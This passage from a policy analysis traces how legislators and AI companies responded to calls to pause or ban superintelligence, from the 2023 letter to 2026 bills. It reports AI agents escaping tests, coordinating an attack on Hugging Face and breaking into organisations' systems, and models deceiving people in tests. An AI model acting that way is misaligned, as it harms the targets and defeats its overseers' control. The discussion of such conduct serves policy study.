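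Rosert and Sauer's argument about expiry applies less directly here, because MIRI wants a ban to end once researchers have solved alignment. But it would be hard to decide when they have. A company or government that wants to resume work will be tempted to announce a solution early, much as Lithuania announced better bomblets. Supporters of a ban who mainly fear what the owner of an aligned system might do with it avoid this difficulty, because progress in alignment would not remove their objection.

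Nobody has built superintelligence, so a ban would not require any country to give up something it already has. The campaigns against blinding lasers and mirror bacteria had the same advantage. Narrow AI systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, could be a partial substitute, as mirror molecules are for mirror bacteria. However, AI does badly on Mint's five conditions. Experts disagree about the danger, companies have invested enormous sums, thousands of people have the relevant skills, and the United States and China both want to lead. Some pioneers have warned of the danger, but many others are still developing AI.

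The biggest difference from the weapons treaties is that an incomplete ban on superintelligence would achieve much less. When Mozambique joined the mine convention and cleared its land, its farmers were safer even though Russia had stayed out. But if one capable country refused to join a ban on superintelligence, a system built there could harm everybody. The same is true of mirror bacteria. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report by the research organisation RAND, says that prevention has to come before the first organism exists and has to include rivals such as China. A partial ban on AI could still delay the danger if the countries outside it were years behind. But an AI ban needs nearly every country to join, as a ban on mirror bacteria does, and it covers something the strongest countries want, as they want nuclear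 weapons. None of these bans has succeeded under both conditions.

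## What governments took up from the 2023 pause letter

The best-known attempt to halt AI development was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop some of their training for six months, a much smaller request than a weapons treaty. No government imposed the pause, but within about 18 months governments had acted on most of the letter's other proposals. It is hard to tell how much the letter influenced them.

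### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The pause was to cover every key developer and be open to outside verification. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to "institute a moratorium". Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

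The signatories also wanted developers to help policymakers set up, at a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities for AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical safety research;
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

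The signatories treated control of the most powerful AI systems as an unsolved problem rather than an unsolvable one. They wrote that even the creators of these systems could not "reliably control" them, but they assumed that time and supervision would help.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the one-sentence statement that called for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no specific measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of those three executives had signed the pause letter, which, unlike the statement, would have required them to stop work.

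The statement was deliberately brief. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble that is longer than the statement. According to the preamble, people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to "open up discussion".

The statement seems to have drawn at least as much attention from officials as the letter did. If officials paid attention only to problems that come with a solution, it should have drawn less. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October. Sunak went on to say that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Officials who mentioned the pause letter often did so while rejecting its main request.

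The comparison is rough, because the statement came ten weeks later, when more people were already paying attention, and had more powerful signatories. Its single sentence was also easier to quote than a page. Although the statement itself proposed no remedy, its signatories were proposing remedies elsewhere. Altman had asked the Senate for licensing two weeks before, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "guardrails" and new institutions in the press release. The comparison suggests that a warning can reach heads of government without a remedy in the text, but it doesn't show how they would have reacted to a statement that there was no remedy.

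### Twelve members of the European Parliament

The first official response came on 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the letter. In a call to action from the European Parliament (2023), twelve members working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they shared "some of the concerns" but disagreed with the letter's "more alarmist statements". They nevertheless said they agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed "significant political attention".

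The letter's main request was a pause, but the members did not ask for one or explain why they had left it out. They promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. They also asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit. Dragoş Tudorache, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News.

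### The Senate hears about the pause

At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, US Senator Josh Hawley asked three witnesses, including industry representatives, whether developers should pause. The official record of the hearing is *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He still disliked what he called a "calendar-clock pause", because he did not know what developers would do afterwards. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, said that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back the release of systems to something like 100 million people without outside review.

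The senators were blunter. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that "the world won't wait" and compared a complete stop to sticking one's head in the sand. Cory Booker said, "There will be no pause", and reasoned that no body existed to enforce one. Marcus agreed with Booker.

These are futility claims, but they came from people who wanted to regulate AI. Booker had said earlier in the hearing that it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing. After dismissing the pause as impossible, the senators kept looking for other measures. Peter Welch wanted a new agency, and Hawley wanted to let people sue AI companies for harm. Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, which Altman favoured and Montgomery was reluctant to support, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. By 25 July the Judiciary Committee had held five hearings on AI that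 year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023).

So the senators kept paying attention to the problem, but redirected that attention from a halt to other remedies. This shift did not reach the decision agenda, since that Congress never voted on a licensing agency for AI.

### The executive order, Bletchley and the AI Act

In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. Companies could still train models of any size as long as they told the government. The order listed models that could evade human control through deception among the dangers.

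Two days later the British government opened the summit at Bletchley Park that produced the Bletchley Declaration. Besides the warning of catastrophic harm, the declaration mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories promised to cooperate on research but accepted no binding limits. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and the United States announced one of its own.

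EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and it came into force the following August. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. One of the Act's recitals repeats the Bletchley phrase about control and alignment almost word for word, but nothing in the Act follows the pause letter as closely.

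| Document | Does it cite the letter? | Does it adopt the problem? | Does it adopt the pause? | Other measures from the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament members' letter, April 2023 | Yes | Partly; it rejects the "alarmist" parts | No | Promises rules for foundation models |
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Yes, in questions and answers | Partly; mostly present harms | No; two senators reject it outright | Discusses an agency, audits and liability |
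| US executive order, October 2023 | No | Yes, among many other risks | No | Reports on large training runs and clusters; guidance on watermarks |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Yes | No | Safety research and testing, without binding duties |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No | Yes, as "systemic risk" | No | A new AI Office; model evaluations; labels on synthetic content |

The EU's threshold for extra duties is close to the size of GPT-4's training run, the point at which the letter would have stopped development.

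Governments took some action on six of the letter's seven listed measures, all but the last, which concerned institutions to cope with disruption. But most of these ideas were already in circulation. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, would have required labels on deepfakes, and the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in September 2022. A match between the letter and a later law is therefore poor evidence that one led to the other. The pattern fits Kingdon's account, in which specialists prepare proposals in advance. The letter added one new proposal, which nobody took up.

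### What the signatories expected

Few of the signatories seem to have expected a six-month pause. In the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). Almost none of these people had signed with much hope of a pause, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line".

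The letter's signatories mostly wanted to draw attention to the risks of AI. Some hoped it would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others hoped it would alert regulators or the public. Many worried less about extinction than about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. They agreed that AI needed some regulation, but not on how strict it should be.

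The paper was coursework and was not peer-reviewed. About a quarter of the people contacted replied, and those with doubts about the letter may have been more eager to explain themselves. Even so, the paper is hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's July statement that the world's leading experts agreed on the need for a pause (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The Institute still wanted the federal government to have the power to impose one.

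If the signatories wanted attention, members of the European Parliament gave them roughly that. But a signatory who considers the request unrealistic may not defend it. When Booker said that nobody would pause, the only signatory in the room agreed, and no witness defended the letter's main proposal. The hearing is therefore weak evidence of how senators would have treated a pause proposal with a serious advocate and an enforcement plan.

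No large developer announced a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its next large model, Gemini. One signatory, the psychiatry professor Peter Reiner, told Struckman and Kupiec he thought companies had slowed down, but admitted it was impossible to know.

### ChatGPT and other reasons for the attention

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost four months before the letter, and millions of people tried it. Its popularity is the obvious rival explanation for what governments did next, and several of the officials involved gave that explanation themselves. Hawley told the Senate hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The members of the European Parliament wrote first that public access to powerful AI had made them reconsider their work, and mentioned the letter after that.

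Some of the work had also begun before either event. EU governments started drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in 2021 and included them in the position they adopted in December 2022. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reports that a separate group of AI experts had called for a broader AI Act shortly before the members published their letter. In Washington, according to PBS, Altman had dinner with dozens of lawmakers the evening before he testified and impressed several of them. Marcus told the senators that he had turned from research to policy in February, after Microsoft kept its erratic new chatbot on the market.

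The effects of ChatGPT and the letter are hard to separate because the letter was a reaction to the new models. I suspect the hearings and the European rules would have happened without the letter, perhaps somewhat later. The letter probably did more to make senators form an opinion on a halt to AI development.

### Did the letter divert attention from present harms?

Some critics thought the letter drew attention to the wrong danger. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called it misleading and accused its signatories of ignoring the real risks in favour of science fiction. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors objected to the letter citing their 2021 paper on language models in its first footnote. They replied that AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracted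 from this.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the diversion argument into three steps that a critic has to show: something changed, such as the amount of hype and investment; talk of extinction caused the change; and the change took attention away from present harms. The paper disputes the second step in particular, arguing that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. But it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

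In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe left the public's concern about present harms unchanged. But an individual can worry about two problems at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question, and cites an argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

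The documents of 2023 are mostly evidence against the claim that talk of long-term risk diverted policymakers from present harms. Blumenthal opened the May hearing by calling the loss of jobs perhaps his "biggest nightmare", and Hawley's list of risks covered jobs, privacy, manipulation and elections. Near the end, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Biden's order had sections on civil rights, workers and privacy. Most of the AI Act concerns present uses of AI, such as hiring and policing.

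Those subjects were still contested seven months after the letter. In Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), an open letter from October, a group of organisations urged the Parliament's negotiators to keep limits on AI in law enforcement, migration and national security. They did not get everything they wanted, mainly because national governments wanted exemptions for their police and border authorities, a demand that had little to do with fears of extinction.

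The critics' best example is the Bletchley summit. Sunak limited it largely to the most advanced models, and more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts called it a missed opportunity that left out the people AI was already affecting. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a similar point in London that week when she asked whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for the person affected. A summit has limited seats and sessions, and the organisers did give most of them to one kind of risk.

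It is less clear that such talk has enough public support to crowd out much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is closer to daily life, such as work, relationships or mental health.

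### The measures since 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal duty to report large training runs. The Commission dropped its proposed directive on AI liability the same year, although the EU had already extended its product liability rules to software. The British and American institutes both survived a change of government but no longer have "safety" in their names. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and are the main binding rules left from this period. In the United States, the letter's idea of compulsory audits has made the most progress in state legislatures, as in Illinois. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition rather than a six-month pause.

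## What legislators took up from the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition, a much stronger demand than the six-month pause in its earlier appeal. Within a year, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress had introduced bills to forbid superintelligence. These bills allow the most direct test of redirection so far because their sponsors have publicly explained why they want a ban.

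### A prohibition with two exit conditions

The statement is one sentence long. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

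Anyone certain that alignment is impossible would have no reason to include the condition about scientific consensus. The signatories claim only that nobody has found a solution yet, so researchers could sign whether they expect one in five years or none this century. The condition about public support has little to do with alignment, since voters might refuse a perfectly safe system that would take their jobs. The Institute's list of concerns begins with economic displacement and ends with extinction. Like MIRI's draft agreement, the proposal falls between a pause and a prohibition.

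More than 29,000 people had signed the statement by the time Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, reported on it that week. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Virgin founder Richard Branson. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of respondents in the organisers' own polling agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and Jain's poll the following year found that few American voters treated AI as a priority.

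### Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The House of Commons debated AI safety seven weeks after the statement appeared, but the term covers more than superintelligence. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one member complained that the government had changed its AI institute's remit from safety to security, and worried that the institute would now overlook biased algorithms, discrimination and threats to freedom of expression. Counting this debate as attention to superintelligence would overstate the statement's influence.

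ControlAI, which had been briefing parliamentarians since 2024, wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the draft would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict the systems that might lead to it, and have the UK start negotiating an international agreement. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI published the text on 7 September 2026, the day before the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to propose it.

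Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which a backbencher proposes without government support. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Members often use them to raise awareness.

In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel called superintelligence a threat to national security and said Britain should put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. He argued that the longer governments delayed international talks, the greater the risk that people would be unable to control AI. This implies that control is still possible, which is a reason to act quickly rather than give up.

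Sobel had already proposed a more modest measure with ControlAI's help, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it, and that Sobel defended it by pointing to coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An amendment to a government bill has a better chance of reaching a vote than a private member's bill, because the government makes time for its own legislation.

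### From a data centre moratorium to a ban

Some members of Congress were interested in superintelligence before the statement came out. On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley introduced a bill to set up a federal testing programme for AI systems. The programme would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and assess, among other things, whether a system could outperform people in most domains or modify itself to escape human control. Under the bill, the government would collect evidence about the danger before deciding what to prohibit.

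On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would immediately halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill's findings cite both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement, making it the clearest trace of the statement in legislation.

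The statement was one of many items in those findings. The bill's congressional text also lists the fortunes of several billionaires beside their plans or predictions for automation. It quotes Bill Gates's remark that humans "won't be needed for most things" and mentions Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. In March, Sanders was already combining the danger to humanity with concerns about jobs and concentrated wealth.

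He then moved on to superintelligence itself. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23.

### What the American bill would forbid

The Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

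Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence between its announcement and its introduction. Their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This might have covered products already on sale. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The later version, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing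 the US government.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Researchers have already observed existing models deceiving people in tests, so a strict regulator could apply this ban to much of today's industry. MIRI's drafters avoided this problem by limiting computation instead.

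A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that had been built, though it is hard to see how it could do so if the system were as capable as the definition requires. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

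The sponsors kept the 2025 statement's prohibition but dropped both conditions for lifting it. Unless Congress repealed it, the ban would remain even if researchers solved alignment and most voters wanted development to go ahead.

### The sponsors' reasons

The sponsors of these bills mostly gave reasons other than that nobody will ever make superintelligence safe. We would expect them to give that reason if despair over alignment had led to the bills.

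| Reason for a ban | Who gave it | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is impossible | None of the three sponsors, as far as their main statements show | |
| Companies are losing control of AI | Sanders, Casar and Sobel | Sanders: the technology "is escaping their control" |
| Jobs | Sanders | "the possible loss of many millions of jobs" |
| Concentrated power | Sanders and Casar | Sanders: "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" |
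| Weapons and national security | Sanders, Casar and Sobel | Casar: superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI" |

Loss of control was the main argument for the American bill. In his office's release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders argued that the heads of AI companies admit they do not fully understand their technology, so letting them make it more powerful would be irresponsible. Casar complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders' office added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

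This is the reasoning behind ordinary product safety law. A health inspector can close a dirty restaurant without believing that a clean one is impossible. Sanders also used a restaurant comparison in the Senate on 2 December, when he called AI a national emergency. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him asking why officials would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick while Congress allowed companies to release a product that might wipe out humanity.

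In the same speech, Sanders accepted that AI might "proceed safely" without any action from Congress. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he then said he would rather be safe than sorry. He quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within a few decades, and Bengio's warning that "we still don't know how" to make sure the machines won't turn against us. These claims about risk and about what researchers have not yet managed resemble the precautionary reasoning that Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect from governments facing a poorly understood technology.

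Sanders also talked about jobs, privacy, children and democracy. He has fought large companies for most of his career, so he could probably have found reasons to restrict this industry even if alignment had looked easy. But he described the future of the human race as his greatest concern, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*.

The AI company employees who endorsed the bill came closer to despair. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" on the current path was an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)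 quotes both. Even Scholz supported a ban only "for the foreseeable future", whereas the bill's ban is permanent.

Neither American sponsor seems to have first preferred a technical solution and then lost hope in it, as redirection would require. Sanders went from proposing one halt to proposing another, and Casar presented the ban as a way to keep AI under control while, in his words, "we still have time". Sobel went from proposing an emergency off-switch to proposing a prohibition, but he has not abandoned the off-switch. The bills show that some legislators prefer a ban when they hear that nobody can yet control a technology, but not that they would react the same way to hearing that nobody ever will.

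The strongest evidence that the sponsors of the American ban consider alignment unsolvable is that the ban is permanent. Legislators who thought alignment could eventually be solved would normally include a way to lift it. But the sponsors may object even to aligned superintelligence, because somebody would own it. They may also have chosen "permanent" because it sounds firmer.

### The break-ins of 2026

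The sponsors talked far more about recent events than about the 2025 statement. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet during tests, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sanders's office. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Sanders told the Senate that Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's healthcare system.

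These were focusing events in Kingdon's sense, and the timing suggests they mattered. Sanders announced his bill about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but more than ten months after the statement. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar said he acted because of the steady stream of news about escaped models and the failure of Congress and the president to respond.

However, the break-ins cannot explain everything. Sanders had proposed the data centre moratorium almost four months before the public knew about them. By February, ControlAI was recommending to British parliamentarians a power to prohibit superintelligence. Both had a remedy ready before the policy window opened, as Kingdon would have advised.

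Other legislators responded to the same events with very different proposals. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines on the safe use of AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties also cited the escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up existing AI oversight bills. Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" than their ban.

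The break-ins seem to explain the timing of legislators' actions better than the content of their proposals. A member who cared only about the break-ins could have demanded better-isolated tests, since some of the models had reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the test. Extending the lesson to systems that do not yet exist also requires believing that AI will become harder to control as it becomes more capable. Hinton, Bengio and the statement's other signatories had been arguing this for years.

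The break-ins and the experts' warnings may both help explain the bans, because the break-ins may have made legislators believe warnings that had previously sounded like science fiction. If so, pessimism about control did contribute to the bans, but legislators needed to see control fail before they acted on it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

On 30 November the heads of two leading AI companies published their own proposals within hours of each other. Neither proposed a ban, and they disagreed about who should set the limits.

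Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their reasoning that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Altman expects that monitoring and alignment will hold back progress in the near term, and that society will then have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be.

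He therefore argues for a limit while assuming that alignment may succeed. People can evidently reach that conclusion without despairing of a technical fix. In Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman also write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

They propose to set thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity indicates a better model. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and would combine it with other tests. Before crossing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models.

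Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language report, lists several gaps in OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures from internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. As described, the proposal depends on agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role.

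Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a law. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish report, sets out his five principles:

- companies assess the risks of models they train or use internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control;
- independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees;
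- companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to make its successors more capable;
- the authorities can stop the training or use of very capable models that fail safety standards.

The waiting period is meant to slow a loop in which each model helps build a better one. Its effect depends on how often new models arrive. If a company finished one every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave the newest model only 30 days to help build the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which under the same assumption would leave 106 days. Safety work would be exempt and the company could keep using its older models, both of which would weaken the effect.

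Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said this was a precaution and not a response to a security breach. The delay did not seem to trouble investors, who had bought shares in the company for the first time that month, and the shares rose 5% on the day.

Amodei rejected a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

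That is an unusually explicit promise of redirection, under which Anthropic would stop building AI if it gave up on making AI safe. But the promise would be hard to keep. Amodei would worry just as much about authoritarian states if he lost hope in alignment, and his shareholders would have their own views. The company alone would also decide when it had given up on making AI safe.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When the limit would end or move | Who would enforce it |
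|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | With scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and its precursors; for a time, all advanced AI | Never for superintelligence; for advanced AI, when federal rules are in place | A new federal department |
| OpenAI | Systems above agreed thresholds of capability | As safeguards and human abilities improve | Companies, by agreement |
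| Anthropic | Models that fail safety standards | When a model meets them | Public authorities |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in rules that bind their competitors. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", and wants common standards so that it does not fall behind by being cautious. Anthropic had already shared draft legislation with a few congressional offices, and the press had obtained a copy. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model and would override some state laws. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state laws.

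Casar replied to Amodei the same evening. "Blog posts are nice," he wrote. "Laws are better."

### How far the bills have got

A single member can introduce a bill, so an introduction shows little more than that member's interest. Nothing suggests that any of the bills to prohibit superintelligence has reached the decision agenda, meaning that a committee or chamber is about to vote on it.

The related bills have made little progress either. Hawley's testing bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and had not reached a floor debate by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate version of the data centre moratorium went to the same committee. The House version was introduced in June 2026, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists it as pending.

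The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will expire when the next Congress begins in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce it. His chances should improve somewhat because Democrats won the November midterm elections. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's essay, notes that they will take control of Congress in January. Democratic chairs will then decide which AI bills get a hearing. However, many Democrats may prefer something closer to Amodei's principles, and possible 2028 presidential candidates have been publishing their own AI plans.

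President Trump is the larger obstacle. He does not seem to have responded to this bill, but he told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He described superintelligence as a race with China and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as the White House Accord and a June order inviting developers to share models with the government before release. Overriding a veto of a ban would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted.

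Sanders told the Senate that 46 of 47 communities had voted to stop or limit the construction of new data centres. The voters were probably more concerned about electricity bills, water and noise than about superintelligence, but enough such votes would still slow AI development.
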